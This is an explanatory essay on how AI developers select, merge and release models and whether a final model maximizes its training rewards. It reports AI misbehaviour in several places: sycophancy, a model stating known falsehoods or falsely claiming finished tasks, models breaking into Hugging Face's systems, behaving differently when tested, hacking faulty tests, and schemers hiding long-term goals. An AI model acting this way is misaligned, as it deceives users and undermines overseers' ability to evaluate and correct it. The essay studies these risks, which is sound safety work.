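If each candidate answers about half of a test's 500 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 percentage points. The highest scorer among 20 equally good candidates would therefore score about 4.2 points above its true accuracy, on average. The developers of the German-English model chose from 22 merges, so a small lead was weak evidence that one merge was better than another.

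Real candidates usually have correlated errors, because they answer the same questions and often come from the same training run. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the overestimate due to selection is

$$m_n\, s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Error shared by all candidates raises or lowers every score equally, so it cannot affect which one scores highest. With ρ = 0.75, the highest-scoring of 20 candidates looks only about 2.1 points better than it is, apart from any shared error.

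If the candidates do differ in quality, selection finds some of the difference. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true scores. With independent errors, the winner's measured lead over the average candidate and its true lead are, on average,

$$\text{measured} = m_n\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}, \qquad \text{true} = m_n\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

With 20 candidates and τ = *s* = 2 points, the top-scoring model appears 5.3 points better than average but is really 2.6 points better. Choosing it was still right, but the developer should not publish the score used to choose it. Testing the model again on fresh questions gives an unbiased score, provided the developer does not use the new result to choose again.

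### When a test becomes a training target

Testing candidates on new questions does not correct a flaw in the test itself. If the judges of a chat test prefer flattering answers, a candidate that tends to flatter will score well with the same judges on new questions too. Unlike luck, this tendency can also carry over to the model's successors.

Many developers build their next candidates from the last winner. For example, a developer might make 20 variants in each round, with scores that vary independently with answer quality (a standard deviation of 2 points) and flattery (a standard deviation of 1 point). Picking the highest-scoring variant raises the score by about 4.2 points per round. Better answers account for four fifths of this gain and flattery for one fifth, matching their shares of the variance. If the variants spread out equally around each new winner, the score rises by about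 21 points in five rounds, with about 17 from better answers and 4 from flattery. The test works as a training target because its results determine which weights are kept, even though no gradients are computed from it.

Selection supplies far less information than gradient training. Choosing one of *n* candidates gives at most log₂ *n* bits, which is 4.3 bits for 20 candidates and 43 bits for ten such rounds. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit per response. For Olmo 3 Think, even one such reward per prompt would give up to 105,000 bits, and pretraining would give 5.5 trillion at an assumed one bit per token. These are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from its data.

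Selection can therefore favor a trait that some candidates already have, but it can hardly build a complicated new one. To find a behavior that occurs in one candidate in a million, a developer would need to test about a million candidates. The same limit applies to motives, which selection can favor only if the candidates already differ in them.

Even a choice that carries only a few bits of information can matter a great deal, as the yes-or-no decision to launch the GPT-4o update did. Test results can also influence a model when a developer sees a failure and writes new training examples or a new reward to correct it. This makes the test a much stronger training target than choosing among finished models could. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI planned to refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.

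### What Anthropic tests and accepts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, covers two products with the same weights but different safeguards, so the company chose one model and released it in two ways. Anthropic did part of its biological and chemical testing on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without harmlessness safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous questions can seem less capable than it is.

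Some of these tests have numerical thresholds. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening, it met every criterion for only 1 of 10 viruses, while even the lower level of concern requires meeting them for all 10.

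Anthropic weighed these scores using judgment, not a formula. It concluded that the model may be able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applied the protections it uses for other such models. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment. It still restricted access to some advanced biology, as it had with Mythos 5. Crossing a threshold of this kind leads to stronger safeguards but does not by itself stop a release.

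Other results could be weighed against each other. On overall misaligned behavior, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false, when it judged the falsehood to be mostly harmless. It also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. But it was less likely to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, and it beat its predecessors on most capability tests. A rule that no behavioral score may get worse would have blocked this release. Safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai improved the responses to harmful requests, so part of that problem could be fixed without changing the weights.

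Anthropic also judges some candidates by comparing them with a model it has already accepted. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues in part that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This saves work, but if each release may be slightly riskier than the last, the risk can build up over several releases to a level that nobody would have accepted in a single step.

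In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes how much these decisions depend on judgment. He thinks most of them turn out well, including the one on new biological weapons, but he wants Anthropic to state how high a score would have changed its mind. He disputes its decision on automated research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed that threshold partly because it had not observed AI doubling the pace of the company's progress for a sustained period. Mowshowitz reports that by the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, the evaluation group METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic again concluded that the threshold had not been crossed. Because the estimate is uncertain and so close to 2, the decision depends heavily on how the company interprets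 the evidence.

### Reviews at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, use by staff and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Before staff can use a model outside the isolated research environment, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Some of these tests replay records of work with OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, as the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

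Staff then use the model for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code. Staff use shows how the model behaves in situations that no benchmark covers, and the results inform the release decision. It also exposes the company to harm from a model that has not passed its final tests. Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and reviews the alerts from staff use. Outside parties also test its most capable models.

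The company's leaders make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. If a model reaches the framework's High threshold for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development.

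Astra was the first model to reach Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The same skill raises a model's coding scores, so improving a model on one target can bring it to a limit set for another.

Thresholds and incidents have already delayed training and releases. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* attributes this to early signs that Astra might reach Critical and to a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI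 later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It says OpenAI's goal, not yet reached, is to produce full safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence like those used in aviation.

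Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous skills and alert thresholds on tests, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches those levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Such conditions are common in the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares companies' policies, lists shared features such as testing schedules and commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before safeguards are ready.

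### Outside testers

The company that wants to release a model usually also runs most of the tests. Outside evaluators can check this work, and Anthropic states that their findings contribute to its launch decisions. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for AI companies, gives three reasons why this access is too late or too limited. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company's own staff are using a model, long before its release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, and its behavior may then not be typical.

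Apollo argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, though it has a stake in this because it is becoming such an evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced a pilot along these lines, in which Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Evaluators who work inside a company during development can report a problem while there is still time to retrain the model. By the final checkpoint, the realistic options are usually to add safeguards, delay the release or accept the result.

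## Whether the final model maximizes a weighted sum of its rewards

Merging, distillation and the choice of a release candidate affect a model in ways that no single reward formula describes. Under ideal conditions, the final model still behaves exactly as if one training run had maximized a weighted sum of the developer's rewards, even if the developer trained the specialist models separately and never computed the sum. Real pipelines usually don't meet those conditions, and some have no fixed sum to maximize.

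### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that every policy is optimal under a reward that gives every response the same score. Any model, including one with random weights, therefore maximizes some reward.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes behavior as the result of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. It shows that any reward can fit any behavior, given a suitable planner. Suppose a model always answers "54" when asked for 7 × 8. It may be perfectly maximizing a reward for saying "54", poorly maximizing a reward for correct answers, or perfectly minimizing a reward that penalizes "54", since its answers would be the same in each case.

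Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the reward. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so a reward and its opposite give about equally simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann, writing about human preferences, concluded that an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and how rational they are, which behavior alone cannot supply.

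With a language model the position is better, because its developers know which rewards they used. They can fix the planner too, by assuming that the model maximizes its average reward minus a KL penalty. But fixing the planner is not enough if the reward remains free. Any policy π that gives every response some probability is the best policy under the penalty for the reward

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

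Cao and colleagues prove the equivalent result for a bonus for randomness, which amounts to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference. The result applies to language models because they normally give every token some probability. For whole responses to a prompt, this reward is unique up to an added constant. For an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing environment, many rewards fit the same policy, but Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can identify that reward.

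The claim becomes testable once the reward has to be a weighted sum of the rewards used in training. For any two responses *a* and *b* to the same prompt, the weights must satisfy

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} = \sum_i w_i\,\big(r_i(a) - r_i(b)\big)$$

The same few weights must satisfy an equation for every pair of responses to every prompt. With two rewards and a hundred possible responses, one prompt alone gives 99 independent equations for two weights, so for most policies no choice of weights satisfies them all. When such weights do exist, two responses that score the same on every reward must keep the relative probability they had in the initial model, which is easy to check.

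### The best case for a weighted sum

Suppose each specialist has reached the best policy for its own reward, and all of them had the same initial model and the same penalty strength β. Each specialist's policy is then proportional to π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*ᵢ(*y*)/β). Raise each policy to a power *w*ᵢ, where the powers sum to 1, and multiply them together:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(y)\Big)$$

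The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards under the same penalty, so combining the trained specialists this way gives exactly the policy that perfect training on the sum would have given. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a method that runs the specialists side by side and multiplies their probabilities as they generate text. Users can then change the weights without retraining.

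In a small example with the user who believes in a flat Earth, the initial model is equally likely to give each of three possible replies. One specialist has learned to maximize correctness and the other approval, with β = 0.2. The product gives each specialist a weight of one half.

| Reply | Correctness reward | Approval reward | Correctness specialist | Approval specialist | Product | Average |
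|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 0.5% | 15.4% | 36.6% |
| Agreement | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 72.7% | 15.4% | 36.6% |
| Tactful correction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 26.8% | 26.8% | 69.1% | 26.8% |

Neither specialist ranks the tactful correction first, but the combined policy gives it 69% of the time. It is the only reply to which both specialists assign a reasonably high probability, and multiplying the probabilities heavily penalizes any reply to which either specialist assigns a probability near zero.

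Averaging the specialists' probabilities gives the tactful correction only 27% of the time. The averaged policy earns 0.58 on each reward, slightly less than the initial model's 0.60. Under this penalty, it is optimal only if both rewards have negative weights of about −0.1. Combining two perfectly trained specialists can therefore produce a policy that isn't optimal for any positive weighting of their rewards.

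The product also has a second property, which connects it with distillation. Let π̄ be the product after dividing by its total *Z*, so that the probabilities sum to 1. For any policy π,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi) - \log Z$$

This follows from writing out the logarithms, since log π̄ is the weighted sum of the log πᵢ minus log *Z*. Only the first term on the right depends on π, and it is zero when π = π̄. A student that minimizes its weighted divergence from all the specialists therefore reaches the optimal compromise between their rewards. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) uses this identity to replace several teachers with one combined target.

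The result depends on the order of the two policies in the divergence. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, prove that minimizing KL(πᵢ‖π) instead leads to the average of the teachers' probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' responses minimizes this version. In the flat-Earth example, the target would be 69% tactful corrections for on-policy distillation from both specialists and 27% for fine-tuning on equal numbers of their responses. *DemoPSD* (2026), which combines a teacher's predictions with the student's own, uses the product because a token then gets a high probability only if both distributions support it, whereas averaging can spread probability over incompatible answers.

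The difference arises only when several teachers cover the same prompts. Most recipes assign each prompt to one specialist teacher, though Beam's developers split some prompts evenly between two teachers.

### Where the result stops being exact

If the specialists trained with different penalties βᵢ, their product still maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards, but the weights differ from the ones the developer chose. The exponent in the product becomes Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ/βᵢ, so with equal *w*ᵢ and penalties of 0.1 and 0.4, the first reward counts four times as much as the second.

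Training without any penalty does more damage, because the specialists lose the information needed to find a compromise. A perfect correctness specialist would always give the blunt correction, and a perfect approval specialist would always agree. Neither policy would contain any sign that the tactful reply scored 0.8 on both rewards. Shi and colleagues give an example with four possible answers, two of which are each the favorite of one specialist. Of the other two, one scores 0.5 on both rewards and the other scores 0, but the specialists behave the same whichever one is better. No method that uses only the specialists can therefore reliably find the good compromise.

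Nearly optimal specialists give a nearly optimal product if they are close to optimal on every response. If no response's log-probability is off by more than *L* in any specialist, the product's log-probabilities are off by at most 2*L* after rescaling, and the penalized objective falls short of its maximum by at most 2β*L*. With β = 0.2 and *L* = 0.1, that shortfall is at most 0.04, compared with a maximum of 0.65 in the flat-Earth example. But errors can add up over a long response. An error of 0.01 per token can reach 10 over 1,000 tokens, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

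One badly mistaken teacher can also outweigh a good one. Di and colleagues give an example with ten possible responses, in which a teacher with a weight of 0.9 gives the correct one 99% of the time. If the other teacher gives the correct response a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the product gives it only about 38% of the time, whereas averaging the teachers' probabilities would keep it at 89%. The product is still optimal for the rewards that the two policies imply, but the second teacher's implied reward for the correct response is so low that even a weight of 0.1 makes that response much less likely.

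If each specialist started from a different model, the reference for their product is the weighted product of those starting models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the result is still optimal for a weighted sum of rewards, with a separate KL penalty toward each reference. Together, these penalties keep the policy close to a blended model that may never have been trained or tested. This applies to specialists that are heavily fine-tuned before reinforcement learning.

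Di and colleagues note that a reference model can also serve as one of the teachers. If a frozen copy of the common initial model gets a weight of one half, the exponents on the specialists add up to one half, which has the same effect as doubling β. Adding such a teacher to limit drift therefore also strengthens the penalty.

**Mixing one token at a time.** The formula multiplies the probabilities of whole responses, but a language model has to choose its next token before it has written the rest. Di and colleagues derive the exact rule. The probability of a token *a* after the text *u* is

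$$\bar\pi(a \mid u) \;\propto\; V(u,a)\prod_i \pi_i(a \mid u)^{w_i}$$

where *V*(*u*, *a*) is the sum, over every possible continuation, of the specialists' weighted product for that continuation. Nobody can compute this sum for long responses, so practical methods leave it out and rescale the probabilities at each token.

Mixing the teachers' predictions token by token can give a completely different result from the exact rule. In Di and colleagues' example, an expert teacher with a weight of 0.9 picks the correct first token 99% of the time. If the first token is correct, the expert is 99% sure of each later token. Otherwise it guesses evenly between two tokens, as the other teacher always does. Token-by-token mixing picks the correct first token 98% of the time for any response length. The exact rule picks it 98% of the time for one-token responses and 85% of the time for 40-token responses.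 The same formula gives 11% for 100 tokens.

This happens because raising probabilities to the power 0.9 increases the small ones relative to the large ones. The total over many equally likely continuations therefore grows more than the total over a few likely ones. In this case, the optimal policy for the stated objective is much worse than the shortcut at giving the correct start.

Distillation can use the same shortcut. *Distill What You Trust* treats the text the student has already written as fixed when it computes each update. With several teachers on one prompt, the student's probabilities for each token then move toward the token-by-token product of the teachers' probabilities. With a single teacher, the two rules agree because both give the teacher's probabilities.

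Shi and colleagues' experiments show that the token-by-token method can work well without a guarantee. Combining three specialists with equal weights improved the overall reward by 12.8% compared with merging their parameters. However, training directly on the summed rewards did better at balancing harmlessness against humor. Shi and colleagues also combined three models of different sizes and training histories, which the theory does not cover. With equal weights, the combination solved 22% of a set of programming problems, fewer than any of the three models alone. Raising the coding model's weight to 0.75 increased this to 45%, more than any of the three alone.

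When the weight changes are small, merging specialists' weights approximates taking a weighted product of their probabilities. Liu and colleagues, who linked distillation to Fisher merging, show that to first order a merged model's log-probabilities change by the weighted sum of its specialists' changes. If the merging coefficients sum to more than 1, the merge also weakens the KL penalty. For example, task arithmetic with λ = 1 and two specialists approximates the best policy for the average of their rewards with half the original β.

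For larger changes, the specialists' behavior does not determine how the merged model will behave. Suppose two networks each have two weights, *a* and *b*. They score each reply and convert the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling.

| | Blunt correction | Agreement | Tactful correction | Tactful share after an equal merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 5*a* | 5*b* | 4(*a* + *b*) | 69% |
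| Network 2 | 5*a* | 5*b* | 4(*a* − *b*)² | 4% |

Both networks start at (0, 0), where all replies are equally likely. Each is identical to the correctness specialist from the earlier example at (1, 0) and to the approval specialist at (0, 1). At the halfway point, the first network gives the optimal compromise, while the second almost never does. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that merging weights is not guaranteed to produce an optimal model, even when every specialist is optimal.

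Developers can check how well the approximation holds for a particular merge. Liu and colleagues compare the merged model's changes in log-probability with the weighted sum of the specialists' changes and measure how much of the variation the sum leaves unexplained. This test needs no labeled answers. If little is left unexplained, the merge approximates the product, but whether the product is optimal still depends on how the specialists were trained.

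### Outcomes that no weighted sum selects

A model might be a sensible compromise between its rewards without maximizing any weighted sum of them. Suppose a developer is choosing among three replies, with correctness and approval scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The third might be a vague remark that opinions differ. Each of the other replies beats it on one score but loses on the other, so it is on the Pareto front. With weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the vague reply always scores 0.4 and at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more, so no weights make the vague reply the best.

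If the model can choose at random, this problem disappears. Giving each of the first two replies half the time earns an average of 0.5 on both rewards, which beats the vague reply. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that with random policies, every point on the Pareto front maximizes some weighted sum with positive weights. The proof covers problems with finitely many situations and actions and assumes that every random policy is available. Language models usually sample their responses at random, so the theorem is a reasonable first approximation for them.

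The theorem also implies that a model maximizes no positive weighted sum of its rewards if another available model is better on every reward. In the earlier comparison of training methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the version trained with GDPO was both more accurate and briefer than the version trained with GRPO. On these measures, then, the GRPO version did not maximize any positive weighted sum of accuracy and brevity, its two rewards. It could still maximize a weighted sum that includes closeness to the initial model as a third objective, if it stayed closer to that model than the GDPO version did.

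This conclusion depends on which alternative models count as available. Rame and colleagues note that a better algorithm or better data can move the Pareto front, so the front is defined only relative to a training procedure. The GRPO model may have been among the best that GRPO could produce.

Random mixing is not always possible or acceptable. A model that always writes its most probable token cannot mix. A network may also be unable to represent the mixture of two others, because it would have to keep following whichever policy it started with. Mixing can also give a good average but individual results that nobody wants. In the flat-Earth example, mixing (1, 0) and (0, 1) means telling half the users that they are right about the Earth being flat. A developer who finds that unacceptable may reasonably prefer the vague reply.

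The same applies to the choice between finished models. In the earlier release example, no weighted sum selected candidate B, which scored 80 for both usefulness and safety. Giving half the users candidate A and the other half candidate C would average 82 for usefulness and 80 for safety, but half the users would then have a model with a safety score of 70.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) therefore distinguishes the Pareto front from the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for some weighted sum, and notes that weighted sums cannot always express what a user wants. Other formulas can select policies on the Pareto front that no weighted sum would select. Tchebycheff scalarization, for example, minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score on each objective. With equal weights of 0.5, it selects the vague reply, whose largest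 shortfall is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, compared with 0.5 for each of the other replies. A model chosen this way still maximizes a function of its rewards, but that function is not a weighted sum.

Even where a weighted sum can reach every point, changing the weights may not give much control over which point is reached. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, all mixtures of the two tie, but after any change in the weights, it is optimal to choose the same action every time. A KL penalty smooths out this jump. If the initial model chooses each action half the time and β = 0.2, raising the weight on the first reward from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the share of the second action from 50% to 65%.

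### When a pass mark acts like a weight

Developers often set a pass mark for safety instead of a weight. Under the right conditions the two are equivalent. Let *f* be a policy's average usefulness and *g* its average safety, and suppose the developer wants the highest *f* for which *g* is at least *c*. The method of Lagrange multipliers combines these into one expression:

$$f(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(g(\pi) - c\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

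If random mixing is available and at least one policy exceeds the pass mark, there is a multiplier λ for which the best policy that meets the mark also maximizes this expression. Since λ*c* is a constant, that policy also maximizes the weighted sum *f* + λ*g*. The multiplier is the amount of usefulness the developer gives up for each extra unit of required safety.

For example, suppose a risky reply has a usefulness of 1 and a safety of 0.5, while a cautious reply has a usefulness of 0.4 and a safety of 1. If average safety must be at least 0.9, the best policy gives the risky reply 20% of the time and has an average usefulness of 0.52. Raising the required safety by 0.01 would reduce usefulness by 0.012, so λ = 1.2. Adding usefulness to 1.2 times safety gives both replies a score of 1.6.

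Because of the tie, any mixture of the replies maximizes the weighted sum, so the weight alone does not determine the 20% policy. With a KL penalty, the optimum is unique. If the initial model gives both replies equally often and β = 0.2, a safety weight of about 1.75 produces 20% risky replies. The penalty strength β is also such a multiplier, corresponding to a limit on how far the policy may move from the initial model.

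If the policy that would be best without the requirement already passes, the multiplier is zero and the pass mark doesn't affect behavior. When the choice is among a few finished models, there may be no suitable multiplier, as with candidate B. If the pass mark applies to each prompt separately, each prompt has its own multiplier. The result still maximizes a weighted sum, but safety has more weight on some prompts than on others.

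A multiplier also depends on the alternatives. If new training raises the usefulness of the risky reply from 1 to 1.3, the multiplier rises from 1.2 to 1.8, even though the pass mark is still 0.9. A company that keeps the same safety requirement for every release therefore acts as if it valued safety differently each time, so weights inferred from one choice may not predict the next.

Whether an agent maximizes a weighted sum can also depend on how it applies a threshold. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that has to reach a threshold on one objective and then do as well as possible on another. When the agent applies the threshold to each action's average value, it ends up with a policy that another available policy beats on average. Its behavior therefore doesn't maximize any weighted sum with positive weights, even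 though its rule sounds like an ordinary constraint.

### Separate prompts and successive stages

Using different rewards for different prompts does not by itself rule out a single objective. If a program checks mathematics answers and a language model grades conversation, the developer is using one reward function defined by cases:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{math}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a mathematics prompt}\\ r_{\text{chat}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a chat prompt}\end{cases}$$

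The relative importance of the two domains matters in practice because one network has to handle both. A policy that could treat every prompt independently would maximize the reward on each one separately, so the domains' relative importance would make no difference.

Distillation with one teacher per prompt fits the same pattern. A perfect student would copy the mathematics specialist on mathematics prompts and the chat specialist on chat prompts, rather than multiply their output distributions together. If each specialist were optimal for its own reward and penalty, the student would be optimal for a combined objective that applies the mathematics reward and penalty to mathematics prompts and the chat reward and penalty to chat prompts.

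However, the developer's labels determine which case applies, and users' prompts have no labels. When someone asks for help with a proof in the middle of a conversation about a breakup, the function *R* does not specify which reward applies, so the training objective does not determine how the model should respond. Reflection tested reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found that its model's two sets of habits had not fully blended.

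Training in successive stages is a harder case. It too has an ideal version in which a weighted sum survives. If each stage reaches its optimum and uses the previous stage's model as its reference, the exponents add up:

$$\pi_2(y) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y)\,e^{r_2(y)/\beta_2} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{r_1(y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(y)}{\beta_2}\Big)$$

*On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a step of this form, multiplying the current policy by the exponential of a weighted sum of its objectives. Because the weighted objectives are added together, training on them in either order gives the same result. In the flat-Earth example with β = 0.2 in both stages, the final model gives the tactful correction 91% of the time, whether it was trained first on correctness or on approval.

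The order of the two stages matters if the second stage keeps the original model as its reference, because training to the optimum then completely erases the effect of the first stage. Training for correctness and then for approval produces the approval specialist, which agrees with the user 73% of the time, while the reverse order produces the correctness specialist, which gives the blunt correction 73% of the time.

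Stopping the second stage early leaves the model between the two specialists. Suppose training moves the log-probabilities 80% of the way from the first specialist to the second. If correctness came first, the model agrees with the user 49% of the time and bluntly corrects them 2% of the time, while if approval came first, it agrees 2% of the time and bluntly corrects them 49% of the time. In this simple case the model still maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards, with a weight of 0.2 on the first stage's reward and 0.8 on the second's, but the order of the stages and the stopping time determine those weights.

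Such a sequence of training stages does not maximize any fixed function as a whole. Suppose a developer trains a model for correctness, then for approval, then for correctness again, each time to the optimum and with the original reference model. The third stage produces the same model as the first. A function that increased at every stage would have to be higher after the third stage than after the first, but it must give the same model the same value.

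Real pipelines rarely return to exactly the same model, but later stages can undo earlier gains, as reinforcement learning did with Olmo 3's approval score. Developers also change length limits, prompts and reference models between stages, often in response to test results. A weighted sum that fits the final model may still exist, but it would have to pass the test on pairs of responses, and training in stages like this doesn't guarantee that.

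## What the final model itself may be pursuing

A model can earn a high reward without aiming at it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. As long as the coin stayed there, the two aims produced the same behavior. Similarly, even if a language model's policy exactly maximized a weighted sum of its rewards, that would not show what the network represents or what its choices are aimed at.

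### Turner's argument about reward

Alex Turner made the best-known case against treating reward as a trained model's goal in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents, because reward mainly strengthens whatever computations led to it.

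In GRPO, for example, the reward enters the update only through the advantage, and nothing in that update requires the network to represent reward.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens computations such as "if trash is in view, grab it". The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but training has never strengthened decisions aimed at the button, so the robot has no particular tendency to seize it. If the robot now pursues clean floors, it may even avoid pressing the button, because doing so would train it to care about something else.

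In response to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the coin or running right. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people mostly want other things. He also doubts that the theorems showing that reinforcement learning reaches the optimal policy apply here, because they assume that the agent tries every action often enough, including the disastrous ones.

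Turner limits the claim in ways that later discussion often left out. He allows that agents may value reward as a secondary aim. A note added in 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. He also wrote that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way he had not yet analyzed. The pretraining text includes a great deal about tests, graders and rewards, so reasoning about them can occur early in reinforcement learning, which will strengthen that reasoning if it raises reward.

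### Replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback, agreed in the comments on the essay that trained policies probably don't purely optimize anything. But he expected training to favor reward-seeking in a model that understands its situation well, because "do what I expect to be rewarded" will tend to beat "complete the task". For example, if 5% of coding problems have faulty tests that only a wrong program can pass, a model that aims to write correct programs can pass at most 95% of the time, while one that aims to pass the tests can pass every time. With perfect tests, both could pass every time, so training would favor neither.

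Lukas Finnveden added that small gaps of this kind nearly always exist when people or learned models do the grading. Steven Byrnes replied that training may never close them. A model that first comes to value the task may not try the responses that would teach it otherwise, and other features of the algorithm can outweigh a slightly higher reward.

Other critics hold that Turner's argument covers a narrow class of systems, because a simple learning algorithm can train a network that itself contains a more sophisticated learning algorithm. In one of their examples, the same learning rule trains two networks to choose repeatedly between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. The first network has no memory. It learns a habit of pulling left, and continues to do so if the rewards swap after training. The second network sees its recent rewards and has trained through many such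 swaps, so it has learned a procedure for following reward. After a swap, it pulls left a few times without success and then changes to the right, with no change in its weights.

Like the second network, a language model can adapt to what it reads. However, its input rarely includes its reward, so it would have to infer what a grader wants.

Some of these critics say that current language models do optimize reward, and cite reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. This evidence is ambiguous. A shorter account of the work by Højmark and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model could hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward.

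Another reply is that developers select for reward whatever the network itself pursues. They compare algorithms, settings and reward formulas and keep the ones that score well. Turner thought this pressure was probably too weak to produce models that care about reward. Developers also reject models that score well in ways they dislike, so they don't select for reward alone.

### Motives that training can select

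In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, offered a way to compare these positions. Their behavioral selection model treats a network's behavior as the combined result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. In a coding model, for example, those actions affect the test results and the judge's score, which contribute to the reward. The reward then affects how much influence the pattern has in the deployed model.

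Three kinds of motive can fit such a process equally well. A fitness-seeker pursues reward or selection for its own sake. A schemer pursues selection as a means to another goal, such as a long-term one it can advance only once deployed. A third kind of model has a collection of narrower drives, such as passing visible tests, pleasing the judge and closing every bracket, which together earn as much reward as either of the other motives.

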